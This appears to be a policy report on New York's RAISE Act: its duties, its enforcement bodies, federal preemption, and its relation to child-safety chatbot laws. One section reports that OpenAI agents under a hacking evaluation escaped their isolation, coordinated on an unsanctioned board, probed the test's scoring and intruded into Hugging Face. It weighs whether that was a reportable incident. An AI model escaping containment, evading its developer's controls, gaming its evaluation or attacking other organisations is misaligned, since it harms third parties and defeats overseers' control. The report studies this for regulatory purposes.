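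### One national standard or state authority

Supporters of preemption argue that up to 50 different sets of rules would raise costs without making anyone safer. Congressman Jay Obernolte's office said H.R. 9925 would "prevent a patchwork of state regulations." The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast reported that $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue the group expects from faster AI adoption. The estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions and covers state AI laws of all kinds, so it is little help in judging a law that applies to a handful of frontier developers.

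The patchwork argument is weaker for frontier laws than for most AI laws, since New York copied most of its text from California. CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, gave a more convincing example of conflicting rules at a Washington panel in December. Keith reports that Schruers described online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal data they need to do so. But age verification is largely a child-safety measure, and the July bill would leave it to the states. The bill would therefore leave some conflicting online safety laws in place while preempting frontier laws that are already nearly uniform.

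The case for federal control is stronger for catastrophic risks. An engineered pathogen would not stay in one state, and the federal government has intelligence agencies and weapons experts that New York lacks. Doug Fiefia, the sponsor of Utah's bill, accepts part of this argument. He told the panel that the federal government should deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines, while states keep authority over children's online safety, deepfakes and fraud. On that view, states would regulate frontier AI only until Congress acts, but would keep regulating child safety permanently.

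Fiefia still opposed preempting state AI laws for three years, a period he called "a lifetime in AI." The July text had already replaced the three-year limit with permanent preemption.

He also argued that states can test different approaches and give Congress examples to follow. H.R. 9925 is good evidence for this. Its definition of catastrophic risk closely resembles the one in California's and New York's laws. It matches New York's law rather than California's in its 72-hour deadline, its ownership statement, and its requirement that the government agree to any change in the schedule for internal-risk summaries. Congress could therefore override the RAISE Act and still adopt much of it.

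Butler wanted Congress to find the strongest state protections and match them nationally. Courts could then set aside a state rule if it directly conflicted with a federal one. Floor preemption is close to what he wanted, but companies could reasonably object that it still lets every state add its own requirements. This might be a modest burden for frontier developers, as long as states keep copying each other's laws.

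### How much shelter child safety provides

So far, the advantage child-safety laws have over frontier laws is political rather than legal. Trump's order, the March framework and the July bill all make some exception for child safety, and none of them is known to make a similar one for frontier safety. But no federal statute yet gives child-safety laws special protection from preemption, and the exemption in Trump's order does not bind the officials who might sue over them.

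The July bill would turn that advantage into law. Under Section 9, protection would depend on what a law requires, so mentioning children in a bill's title would not be enough. If Utah had passed its bill, the child protection plan would probably have survived and the public safety plan would not. New York could not have saved the RAISE Act by adding a chapter on chatbots.

This could still lead to displacement in future, because a legislator with time for one AI bill might choose the kind that Congress is less likely to override. There is no sign that this happened with the RAISE Act, and the November outline would weaken the incentive, since a strict enough frontier law could survive. But if Trahan keeps the clause on minors, even a weak child-safety law would survive, whereas a stronger federal law would override a weak frontier law.

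## How the law operates from January 2027

Congress has not overridden the RAISE Act, so developers need to be ready for it by 1 January 2027. The law now forms Article 44-B of New York's General Business Law, according to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026). Bigco, the invented developer with $3 billion in annual revenue, has every duty in the article. Newlab, which has one frontier model and $20 million in revenue, has only some of them:

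| Duty | Newlab | Bigco | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about a model | Yes | Yes | By the time it releases a new or substantially modified model |
| Add summaries of risk assessments | No | Yes | At the same time |
| Report critical safety incidents | Yes | Yes | Within 72 hours, or 24 if death or serious injury is imminent |
| Avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes | Always |
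| Publish and follow a safety plan | No | Yes | From 1 January 2027, with a review at least once a year |
| Send DIGIT summaries of risks from internal use | No | Yes | Normally every quarter |
| Register and help pay for DIGIT | No | Yes | By 1 January 2027, with renewal at least every two years |

### Bigco's first year

Bigco registers by filing a disclosure statement through DIGIT's online portal. According to the text on the New York State Senate website, the statement must give its business names, its main address, any New York offices and three contacts. Because Bigco is private, it must also list everyone who has owned at least 5 percent of it in the past five years. If it went public, it would have to name only owners of 50 percent or more, which many public companies don't have.

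The Act forbids large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York without a current statement, but DIGIT's penalty for doing so is only $1,000 a day, after notice and a hearing. A year without registering would cost Bigco $365,000, about as much as it earns in an hour. The Attorney General could perhaps seek a larger penalty, because the statement is also a document the Act requires Bigco to send. The Paypers reports that a state spokesperson would not explain how the state would enforce the law against unregistered companies.

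Bigco must also have its safety plan, which the Act calls a frontier AI framework, on its website. The plan has to explain in detail how Bigco decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects unreleased weights. Bigco sets its own risk thresholds. If it promises that two outside teams will test any model capable of expert-level help with pathogens, it breaks the law by releasing such a model after a single test. The same release might be legal if Bigco had promised only to "consider" outside testing.

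Bigco can change the plan, but must publish any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days. It could therefore try to weaken a promise on 1 June, release a model the next day and publish the change on 30 June. The Attorney General could argue that the published version still bound Bigco on the day of release, and the Act does not clearly settle the point.

When Bigco releases a new model, its transparency report must contain basic facts about the model and summaries of Bigco's risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. A system card, the technical document that many developers already publish with a model, is enough if it contains this information. Making a model available to a few selected customers for their own use counts as a release, but giving it to a company mainly to evaluate it does not.

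Bigco may use an unreleased model internally for months without publishing a transparency report, but it must send DIGIT summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. DFS guidance sets a deadline of 30 days after each calendar quarter, according to a compliance guide in the National Law Review. Bigco's summary for January to March 2027 would be due by 30 April, unless DIGIT agreed to another schedule. The word "any" may leave a gap, because a company that made no assessment would have nothing to summarise. However, Bigco must describe in its safety plan how it assesses these risks, and it must follow that plan.

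Incidents have much shorter deadlines. Suppose that at 3 p.m. on a Tuesday, Bigco's staff find logs that give them good reason to believe a critical safety incident has occurred. Bigco has until 3 p.m. on Friday to report it to DIGIT, even if staff are still investigating. The report needs only the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies and whether internal use was involved, and Bigco can amend it later.

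If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, Bigco must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. It must still send DIGIT the 72-hour report, according to the DFS guidance described by Infobae. Members of the public can also report suspected incidents.

The Attorney General can seek penalties from Bigco, but not from Newlab, for missing or inadequate documents, misleading statements, unreported incidents and failure to follow its own plan. The maximum for a first violation is $1 million, about three hours of Bigco's revenue. Three violations could cost up to $7 million, but the Act does not specify whether a report that is ten days late counts as one violation or ten.

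### Who runs and enforces the system

Hochul proposed DIGIT on 13 January 2026 as the state's central body for digital safety but gave no details of its structure or authority, according to National Law Review's *New York Governor Unveils New AI Agenda* (2026). On 21 September, Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026) reported that DIGIT's first full-time employee, Marc Gilman, would be deputy director for the Act. Gilman is a technology lawyer who used to run compliance at Theta Lake, an AI security company.

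Technology and cybersecurity specialists at DFS were already working on the Act, as were the state's technology and homeland security agencies. The governor promised more full-time staff "in the coming weeks and months" but did not say how many, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*.

Large developers will pay DIGIT's costs of administering the Act in "pro rata shares". The Act does not specify how to calculate these shares. DFS might divide the costs equally, by revenue or by number of models.

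For example, DIGIT could use its rulemaking power to seek copies of safety plans or follow-up information after an incident. It can also accept federal incident reporting in place of New York's if the federal standards are at least substantially equivalent. A developer that chose this option would send DIGIT a copy of each federal report. New York could therefore reduce duplicate paperwork without Congress overriding its law.

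On 17 November, Attorney General Letitia James announced the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement and Transparency (ASSET) Unit, which will lead enforcement of the Act. StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026) identified its head as Cristy Phillips, previously special counsel in the office's Economic Justice Division. The unit will sit in that division and work closely with its internet bureau, according to Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026). Legal 500's *NYAG’s New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026) reported that James was still trying to hire the unit's lawyers ten days after the announcement.

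James had already asked AI workers in September to report dangerous or illegal conduct through a confidential portal, according to Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG’s Whistleblower Push*. The portal gives her a source of information besides the companies' own reports. But it doesn't replace the whistleblower protections that the sponsors dropped in 2025, so employees may still fear losing their jobs.

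The state has disclosed more funding for research than for the regulator. The New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research, at Binghamton University, has a $30 million gift from donors led by Bloomberg LP co-founder Tom Secunda and $25 million from the State University of New York, according to EIN Presswire's *Independent AI Research Center Coming to SUNY Binghamton*. About 80 researchers from around the state will contribute. They will use computers belonging to Empire AI, a consortium with roughly $340 million in public money and $160 million in private investment, according to Diario Libre's *Nueva York abre un centro para analizar los riesgos y la seguridad* (2026).

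The centre will test advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review companies' safety plans. One of its leaders, Greg Morrisett of Cornell Tech, wants to study how to stop AI agents from escaping their test environments, according to CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research*. CBS also quoted Cristin Frodella, an adviser to the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, who said the risks went beyond a child's homework or bad advice from a chatbot. She was more worried about systems so capable that their makers could not fully predict them. This is a small sign that child-safety campaigners were still arguing for frontier safety after the Act passed.

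### Whether OpenAI would have had to report the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its AI agents' hacking abilities, some of the agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) says the company found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack.

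The Act was not yet in force, but the intrusion is a good test of its definitions. The Act applies only to frontier models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York, so OpenAI would first have had to decide whether it covered the model. If the agents used an unreleased model that OpenAI had trained and tested elsewhere, the company could have argued that the Act did not apply. The state might have replied that a model operates wherever it acts, including on any New York computers it breaks into.

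If the Act did apply, three of its four kinds of critical safety incident probably would not cover the intrusion. Two of them, unauthorised access to model weights and loss of control, count only if somebody dies or is injured, and the intrusion caused no known injury. Agents breaking into another company seems a fair example of lost control, but it does not count without a death or injury.

The intrusion more closely matches the category of harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. The definition of catastrophic risk covers cyberattacks by unsupervised models and models that evade their developer's control. But there is no sign that the intrusion caused more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in property damage, as the definition requires. A lawyer might argue that smaller harm should count if the same behaviour could have caused a catastrophe, but it would be odd to say that a risk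 of mass casualties had come about when nobody was hurt.

The remaining clause, on deception, does not require any injury. It has several conditions, and OpenAI could have disputed most of them:

- The model must use deceptive techniques against its developer. Escaping from a test environment is not necessarily deceptive. METR found that the agents had exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board, which might count if they had tried to hide or disguise what they were doing.
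- It must do so to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The agents' isolation was a control, and they got around it. But METR thought they were mainly trying to understand how the test's scoring worked, so OpenAI could have said that subverting the control was not their purpose.
- The deception must happen outside an evaluation designed to produce it. OpenAI was running an evaluation, but of hacking rather than of deception against OpenAI. This exception therefore probably would not have helped the company.
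- The behaviour must show materially increased catastrophic risk. Hundreds of agents attacking a real company together is evidence that a much worse attack could happen. OpenAI could have answered that a single intrusion was still far from mass casualties or $1 billion in damage.

OpenAI could reasonably have decided that it did not have to report the intrusion, although the deception clause makes this uncertain. If that clause applied, the finding on 20 July would have been enough to start the 72-hour period, and the report would have been due by 23 July. The same question already arose under California's SB 53, which was in force and had the same incident definition but a 15-day deadline.

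The June 2025 text would have made a report much more likely. It covered events that provided demonstrable evidence of increased risk and involved either a model autonomously doing things its users had not asked for or a critical failure of technical controls. The intrusion appears to fit both descriptions. Hochul's amendments, signed four months before the intrusion, therefore removed the clearest grounds for reporting such an event.

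Under the final Act, the Attorney General could still have investigated whether OpenAI had kept any promise in its safety plan to isolate agents during tests. OpenAI would also have had to send DIGIT a summary of any assessment it made of catastrophic risk from its internal use of the model. DIGIT probably could not change the statute's definition of a critical safety incident, but it could consider requiring separate reports on escapes that caused no injury.

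James could also use other laws. According to Mondaq, she has said she will pursue hacking under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. According to Legal 500, a few states have sued or are considering action over intrusions by AI agents, and they have generally relied on consumer protection law.

The incidents of summer 2026 may partly explain how energetically New York prepared to enforce the RAISE Act, but not why it enacted the law, which was final on 27 March. James's request for whistleblowers, Gilman's appointment and the ASSET Unit all came after the incidents, and Spangler mentioned the recent escapes when reporting the appointment. But Hochul had proposed DIGIT and announced the Binghamton centre in January, so some of the preparation would probably have happened anyway.

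### Secrecy, releases and staff

Incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use are exempt from New York's freedom of information law. DIGIT will produce its first annual report in 2028, but the incident information in it must be anonymised and aggregated. The public might learn, for example, that there were two incidents in 2027, but not which companies or models were involved. The Act requires DIGIT to send the report to the governor and legislative leaders but does not expressly require publication, although the governor's September announcement called it a public report.

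Some secrecy is justified, because an incident report might describe a weakness that criminals could use, and a company may be more candid if its competitors will not read what it sends. But neither reason requires hiding a company's name forever, especially after it has fixed the problem. DIGIT can pass reports to the Attorney General and other government bodies, but outsiders will find it hard to judge whether DIGIT responds well to incidents they cannot identify.

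Another objection is that the state cannot stop a dangerous release. If Bigco's assessment found that a new model might help somebody cause a pandemic, the Act would require Bigco to publish a summary of that result, with any permitted redactions. The Act would not let DIGIT delay the release while officials checked the safeguards. Releasing the model would break the Act only if it violated Bigco's own plan or another duty, and any penalty would come after the release.

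The Act's defenders can reply that public promises still put pressure on a company, even when the fine is small. Customers, investors and employees can see what it promised, and a court case could show that it lied. That pressure is weaker when the promises are vague. Hochul has said the state could look into requiring a "kill switch" for AI models, which Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026) described as a way to isolate or shut down an advanced model that was out of control. The switch could limit damage from a model already in use, but would not by itself give officials a say over its release.

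The Binghamton centre cannot fill this gap either. Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* objected that the centre can study only what companies disclose publicly, which excludes unreleased models. Researchers can learn a good deal by using a released model, but the Act does not entitle them to test it before release or to inspect the developer's internal logs.

DIGIT's small size matters less than it would for most regulators because it oversees only a handful of large companies and can bill them for more staff. Still, checking whether a company followed its safety plan is much harder than reading the plan, and it requires people who understand how companies train and test models. StateScoop described a survey in which 75 percent of responding states considered insufficient staffing a major challenge in overseeing AI. The survey covered the governments' own AI programmes,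 so it is weak evidence about DIGIT, but New York will be competing for some of the same specialists.

DIGIT and the ASSET Unit also handle other technology laws, including laws on child safety. DIGIT will focus on frontier developers first, according to EIN Presswire's *In the Finger Lakes Region, Governor Hochul Highlights First Statewide Moratorium*, but its intended role covers online safety more broadly. A complaint from an injured child's parents is likely to seem more urgent than an inadequate paragraph in a developer's safety plan, so frontier safety could lose attention to child safety during enforcement, even though it did not visibly do so when the Act passed.

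DIGIT's funding offers some protection against this. The charges on large developers are for the costs of administering the RAISE Act, so DFS could not properly spend them on chatbot investigations. The Act provides no similar funding for the Attorney General's unit, where the same lawyers may have to choose between the two kinds of case.

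## Child-safety and chatbot laws passed in the same period

New York enacted three chatbot laws between May 2025 and November 2026, so the Attorney General's lawyers will have plenty of child-safety work alongside the RAISE Act. Whether child-safety politics displaced the Act depends on whether those laws also competed with it earlier, while legislators and the governor were deciding its contents.

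### Lawsuits, hearings and inquiries

The best-known case in the campaign for chatbot laws began in August 2025, when Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI. In September, his father and other bereaved parents testified before a US Senate subcommittee, and the Federal Trade Commission opened its inquiry. In October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI, accusing it of hurting children and deceiving adults, according to Boston 25 News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*.

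Politicians have cited the Raine case ever since. When Hochul signed New York's chatbot law for minors that month, she claimed that ChatGPT had mentioned suicide 1,275 times in its conversations with Raine, six times as often as he had, according to El Comercio's *Nueva York limita los chatbots de IA para menores*.

Many teenagers also use chatbots. Yanes (2026) cites a Common Sense Media survey in *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human*, in which 72 percent of 13- to 17-year-olds had tried an AI companion and 52 percent used one at least a few times a month. In a RAND study, 19.2 percent of people aged 12 to 21 had asked a chatbot for advice or help when they felt sad, angry, nervous or stressed. These figures don't measure harm, but they help explain why a legislator would expect voters to care.

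### What a count of laws can show

A fall in the share of bills about frontier safety would not prove that child-safety bills displaced them. Suppose legislators introduce 10 frontier safety bills and 40 child-safety bills in one year, then 12 and 108 in the next. The frontier share falls from 20 percent to 10 percent, even though there are two more frontier bills, because the number of child-safety bills grew much faster.

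A rising number of frontier bills would not rule out displacement either. Legislators might have introduced even more, say 20 in the second year, if chatbots had not taken up their time, and trackers only cover bills that were introduced.

Enacted laws are easier to count than bills, but there are very few of them. The table counts each law in the year the governor signed it. The child-safety row includes only chatbot and AI-toy laws that mainly protect minors or vulnerable users. It draws on Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*, Sheppard's *New York Takes A.I.(m) At AI Chatbots That Interact With Kids* (2026) and news reports. Its count is a minimum because law firms' lists are not complete surveys.

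| Kind of law | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Child safety | At least 5: California, Illinois, Nevada, New York, Utah | At least 6: California, Georgia, Oregon, Washington, and two in New York |
| Frontier safety | 2: California, New York | 1: Illinois |

On this count, frontier laws fell from two of seven laws to one of seven. This is weak evidence of a trend, because the direction depends on which year the RAISE Act is assigned to. Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 and the amendments that replaced its text in March 2026. If the Act is counted in 2026 instead, frontier laws rise from one to two, and their share rises from 17 percent to 25 percent.

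The yearly number also leaves out existing laws from earlier years. Two states had frontier safety laws at the end of 2025, and three did a year later. California and New York had less reason to pass another in 2026, but a state can keep adding chatbot laws when new products appear, as New York did with toys.

Polls do not settle whether voters see child safety and frontier AI safety as competing concerns. In an NBC exit poll cited by Lau and colleagues, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate, but the question did not separate chatbots, bioweapons and electricity bills. Pollsters could learn more by asking the same people about both kinds of harm, and then which law they would choose if they could have only one.

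### The companion law of 2025

New York enacted its first chatbot law through the state budget in May 2025, a month before the legislature passed RAISE. According to the New York State Senate, the law drew on proposals that Senator Kristen Gonzalez, who chairs the Senate's technology committee, first introduced in 2024. Pluribus News listed similar bills under consideration in California, Minnesota, New Hampshire and North Carolina. Minnesota's would have barred minors from companion chatbots.

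New York required much less. The Office of Governor Kathy Hochul's *Letter Notifies AI Companions About New Safeguards* describes two main duties that a company operating an AI companion has had since 5 November 2025. It must detect signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and direct the user to a crisis service. It must also remind users at the start of a session, and every three hours if the session continues, that they are not talking to a human. The law protects adults as well as children, so companies do not need to check anyone's age.

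New York's Attorney General can seek up to $15,000 a day for a violation of the state's AI companion law, and the money goes to suicide prevention, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*. California's SB 243, signed five months after New York's law, also requires an annual report to the state from July 2027.

### The chatbot law for minors

The second law is much stricter. Gonzalez introduced it as S9051 on 27 January 2026, after working on it with Attorney General Letitia James's office and Common Sense Media, according to the New York State Senate's *State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Introduces Bill*. Alex Bores sponsored the companion bill, A10379, in the Assembly.

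The Senate's final print of the bill lists twelve kinds of "unsafe AI companion features" that companies may not offer to minors. Some involve encouraging suicide or producing sexual material. Others would restrict ordinary chatbot behaviour, including flattery, personal opinions and unprompted questions about the user's feelings. A chatbot also may not use personal information that a minor gave it more than twelve hours earlier or in any previous session.

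Suppose a 15-year-old in Buffalo asks a chatbot for help with algebra and mentions that she is nervous about a test. The chatbot can explain the algebra. If it greets her the next day by asking whether she still feels nervous, it probably breaks two of the rules by raising her emotions unprompted and using something personal from an earlier session. If it adds that it is proud of her, it probably also breaks the rule against suggesting that it has human emotions.

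The company may offer the restricted features only after using a permitted method to establish that the user is not a minor, so a company that doesn't check ages must withhold them from everyone, including adults. Clicking a box to say "I am over 18" does not count. But if the girl got past a reasonable check, the company would probably not be liable, because the law treats her as a covered minor only once the company actually knows she is one.

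The law also covers much more than products sold as companions. It applies to generative AI that holds an ongoing conversation and adapts to the user, which on a natural reading includes ChatGPT and Claude. It exempts customer-service and research tools only if they cannot discuss anything else. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, quoted by Boston 25 News, asked "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins." That is a fair question about a ban on flattery, because a tutor who tells a pupil her essay is good may be encouraging her, flattering her or just assessing the essay accurately.

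Reports disagree about when the law takes effect. The text gives 1 January 2027, the same day as the RAISE Act. On 20 November, The Legal 500's *New York Enacts AI Chatbot Safeguards For Minors* (2026) gave the same date. Engadget's *New York governor signs AI chatbot child safety law* instead reported a six-month delay. Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) cites a news report that gave 1 June 2027 and notes that Hochul's approval memo might have changed the date. If she and the legislature agreed on a later start, they would need a chapter amendment to make it law, and the January date stands until one passes.

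Hochul signed the third law on 24 November 2026. It bans the manufacture and sale of toys with AI chatbots in New York for five years, starting 90 days after she signed it, according to BTPM's *NY Gov. Hochul signs five-year statewide ban on AI chatbot toys* (2026). She cited a consumer group's tests of toys for children aged 3 to 12, in which some toys discussed sex in depth or gave advice on where to find matches. A state task force will study how such toys affect children's development during the ban.

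### Tougher terms than the RAISE Act

| | RAISE Act | Companion law | Chatbot law for minors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bill | S6953-B / A6453-B | Part of budget bill S3008-C | S9051-B / A10379-C |
| Main sponsors | Gounardes and Bores | Hochul's budget, drawing on Gonzalez's proposals | Gonzalez and Bores |
| Passed | 12 June 2025 | May 2025 | 4 and 5 June 2026 |
| Senate vote | 58 to 1 | None of its own | Unanimous |
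| Signed | 19 December 2025; amendments 27 March 2026 | May 2025 | 28 October 2026 |
| Takes effect | 1 January 2027 | 5 November 2025 | 1 January 2027, according to the text |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million, then $3 million | $15,000 a day | $25,000 per violation |

The chatbot law's $25,000 fine is much smaller than the RAISE Act's penalties, but it could add up faster because the law does not define what counts as a single violation. If a court counted each affected child separately, fines for 40 children would total $1 million, and a popular chatbot has far more than 40 young users.

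The Attorney General also has stronger powers under the chatbot law than under the final RAISE Act, which does not provide for any court orders. The chatbot law lets her ask a court to stop a violation, make a company give up its profits, and order the company to destroy data it collected unlawfully and any algorithm trained on that data.

The chatbot law, which became law in 2026 to protect children, also voids contracts that shift a company's liability to its users and makes affiliated companies jointly liable if they arranged their structure to avoid paying. The RAISE bill had very similar clauses for frontier developers when Gounardes introduced it in March 2025, but its sponsors removed them before the June vote. Bores sponsored both bills, so he may have reused the wording.

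California's frontier law, SB 53, lost its audit requirement after technology lobbyists objected. In September 2026, Newsom signed a law requiring chatbot developers to assess the risks to children, show how they tried to remove those risks and submit to an independent audit, according to Boston 25 News.

This is good evidence that child-safety bills are politically easier to pass, but it isn't evidence that they weakened frontier safety bills, because both RAISE and SB 53 had lost these provisions before the stricter child-safety laws existed. The later laws might even help frontier safety bills, since a legislator who wants to restore audits for frontier developers can now point to a state that requires them for chatbots.

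Child-safety bills also lose provisions. Bot Mutiny found that New York's chatbot bill originally let injured users sue for punitive damages, but the signed version leaves enforcement to the Attorney General. Concern for children is unlikely to explain why a children's bill was weakened, and it need not explain the RAISE bill's losses, which came in the same legislature and under similar lobbying.

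### Sponsors, floor time and the governor's attention

Largely the same legislators sponsored the RAISE Act and the chatbot laws, so one group of sponsors could hardly have lost out to the other. Bores sponsored the chatbot law in the Assembly. Gounardes co-sponsored it in the Senate, as did Tony Palumbo, one of the Republicans who had sponsored RAISE. Gounardes also sponsored the toy ban in the Senate.

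Sponsors' time is limited, so the chatbot bill could still have competed with the RAISE amendments for it. Both were before the legislature from 27 January to 11 March 2026. The chatbot bill left the Senate's technology committee on 25 February, according to the New York State Senate's *AI Chatbot Ban for Minors Passes Internet & Technology Committee*, and both measures later passed. This is weak evidence against displacement, because Hochul and the sponsors had already settled the amendments in December and needed only the votes.

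The bills did not compete for floor time. The companion law passed as part of the budget in May 2025, before the rush in which RAISE passed. The Senate approved the chatbot law on 4 June 2026, according to Pluribus News' *New York lawmakers expand chatbot protections for kids*, and the Assembly followed the next day. By then the RAISE amendments had been law for more than two months.

RAISE and the child-safety bills would most plausibly have competed for Hochul's attention, and December 2025 is when it would have mattered. She was then dealing with more than 100 bills and spent weeks negotiating chapter amendments, according to WAMC's *New rules for NY prisons, artificial intelligence* (2025). Her time was split among RAISE, prison cameras and many other matters. Gonzalez had not yet introduced S9051, so no chatbot bill was competing with RAISE for her time.

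A social media bill was perhaps a better candidate for a trade with the RAISE Act, but Hochul signed both at around the same time. The social media law requires warning labels for minors about addictive features. Washington Examiner's *New York to require ‘warning labels’ for social media* mistakenly called it the RAISE Act. The technology bill Hochul rejected the month she signed RAISE concerned the privacy of health data, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hochul Signs a Wave of Tech Legislation in NY* (2025).

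Governor Hochul treated the chatbot law as more useful to her politically than RAISE. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* (2026) noted that by June 2026 she had made controlling large technology companies a central part of her re-election campaign. MultiState's *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing* suggested that she might sign popular bills before the election and leave controversial ones until afterwards. She signed the chatbot law at a press conference six days before the vote and called herself "New York's mom Governor" in the announcement. She had not signed RAISE until the last days of the previous year.

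Yet her administration kept working on frontier safety during the same campaign. It announced the first full-time official for the RAISE Act in September 2026, five weeks before she signed the chatbot law, and opened the Act's registration portal a week after the election. If the chatbot law drew her staff away from RAISE, it caused no visible delay.

### The parents' letter and other shared supporters

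On 12 December 2025, more than 150 parents from Potsdam to Brooklyn wrote to Hochul asking her to sign the RAISE Act as the legislature had passed it. Some had lost children to what they described as the harms of chatbots and social media. The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies, published the letter.

The parents supported RAISE instead of asking for a chatbot law, arguing that the bill would help children like theirs. If a company found a "catastrophic failure mode", such as a model that encouraged minors to harm themselves, helped make bioweapons or evaded its own safety checks, the bill would require the company to fix the problem before release.

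That was mostly wrong about self-harm. The ban on releases applied only to critical harm, and one teenager's suicide would not have met the threshold of 100 casualties in that definition.

However, the June text did not require all the casualties to come from one incident. It also covered conduct by a model that would be a crime if a person committed it, provided there was no meaningful human intervention, and intentionally helping somebody attempt suicide is a crime in New York. A lawyer could therefore have argued that a model likely to push 100 teenagers into serious self-harm, in 100 separate conversations, posed a risk of critical harm. A court might well have rejected this, especially because the teenagers' part in the conversations could count as human intervention. Hochul's amendments removed the argument by requiring a single incident, and also removed the ban on releases.

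Hochul had sent her rewrite of the bill shortly before the parents' letter. The sponsors won back some provisions in the week after the letter, but nothing connects those gains to the parents. The Tech Oversight Project (2025) followed up on 15 December by demanding that she not weaken the bill. Hochul still weakened it, and the cuts included the part the parents had singled out.

People worried about catastrophic risk were lobbying Hochul at the same time. *Consider calling the NY governor about the RAISE Act*, a post on the forum LessWrong, asked readers to call her office. It cited a prediction market that put the chance of the bill becoming law at 80 percent on 8 December, but warned that even a badly weakened law would count as a success in that market. The post's readers and the bereaved parents wanted the same thing from Hochul that week, though for very different reasons.

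The alliance continued in 2026. In June the Tech Oversight Project (2026) urged Hochul to sign the chatbot bill, and thanked Bores, Gonzalez and James for it. Common Sense Media, which had supported RAISE alongside Gonzalez in 2025, helped write the chatbot bill and campaigned for it. The group's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) presents the bill as a way to hold companies accountable for products that simulate companionship. These groups did not abandon one cause for the other. They may still have spent less on frontier safety than they would have if chatbots had not been an issue, but nobody has published their budgets by subject.

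### The same opponents

Many of the opponents overlapped as well. Tech:NYC, which had thanked Hochul when she signed RAISE, called the chatbot law deeply flawed. According to El Comercio, the group warned that companies might stop minors from using tools for tutoring, homework, coding and career advice. The Business Council of New York State objected in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* that an earlier version covered reading tools, shopping assistants and business software, none of which, it said, caused the harms the bill was meant to address. The final exemptions for customer service and internal business tools address part of that objection.

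CCIA (2026), the trade group that also favours preemption, asked Hochul to veto the bill. It wanted the law to protect only children under 13, the age used in federal privacy law, arguing that a 16-year-old doing research has different needs from a 7-year-old playing games. This argument is reasonable when applied to flattery or personal opinions but weak when applied to suicide, since Adam Raine was 16.

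CCIA also argued that the bill "completely ignores" the companion law of 2025, but the bill takes its definition of an AI companion from that law and states that it does not repeal or change it. Companies will have to comply with both laws, which may be inconvenient, but a company can remind teenage users that they are talking to a machine and also refrain from flattering them.

This opposition bears on the worry that the attacks on Bores pushed other legislators towards chatbot bills as a safer choice. The Tech Oversight Project claimed in June 2026 that large technology companies had "killed or gutted chatbot safety bills in state after state" that year. It was praising New York for holding out, so it had a reason to exaggerate. But opponents did ask for a veto in New York, and Tech:NYC was happier with the final RAISE Act than with the chatbot law. Legislators could not have avoided industry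 opposition by backing S9051, although nobody is known to have spent millions against Gonzalez over it.

### A shift from developers to uses

MultiState described New York's 2026 session as "a shift from regulating AI developers to regulating how AI is used." Its examples were chatbots, labels on AI-generated content, prices set with personal data, and the effect of AI on jobs. A displacement argument would start from this observation, which is largely accurate. The year after RAISE passed, its Assembly sponsor put his name to a chatbot bill, and the legislature did not pass a second frontier safety law.

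But children were only part of that shift. If attention moved away from frontier models, some of it went to work and shopping, as with the law on supermarket prices. The legislature was also still acting on AI developers. It passed a bill by Gounardes and Bores that would make them disclose the data they used to train generative AI models, and another that would make DNA manufacturers screen orders for dangerous pathogens. The second bill addresses one of the same catastrophes as RAISE, but through DNA orders rather than AI models.

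Displacement would be a better explanation if an attempt to strengthen the RAISE Act in 2026 had lost out to the chatbot bill. Such an attempt could have added provisions missing from the final law, such as independent audits, whistleblower protection and the ban on unreasonably dangerous releases. Route Fifty's *It was a pretty good year for regulating AI in New York* (2026) lists several proposals that the legislature left for another year, none of them a frontier safety bill. They include Gonzalez's New York AI Act, which would have set ethical and transparency rules for AI developers, and a requirement to label AI-generated content.

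That could mean the sponsors were too busy with chatbot bills to write one. They also had simpler reasons to wait: they had just spent a year getting the RAISE Act past the governor, the act would not take effect until January 2027, and a bill reopening the deal in the same session would have gone back to the governor who had insisted on the deal.

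## Frontier safety bills in other states

While New York's sponsors waited, legislators elsewhere took up frontier safety bills of their own. These are the best-documented bills of 2025 and 2026:

| Bill | What happened | Stated reason for failure |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Newsom signed it in September 2025 | – |
| New York RAISE Act | Hochul signed it in December 2025 and the amendments in March 2026 | – |
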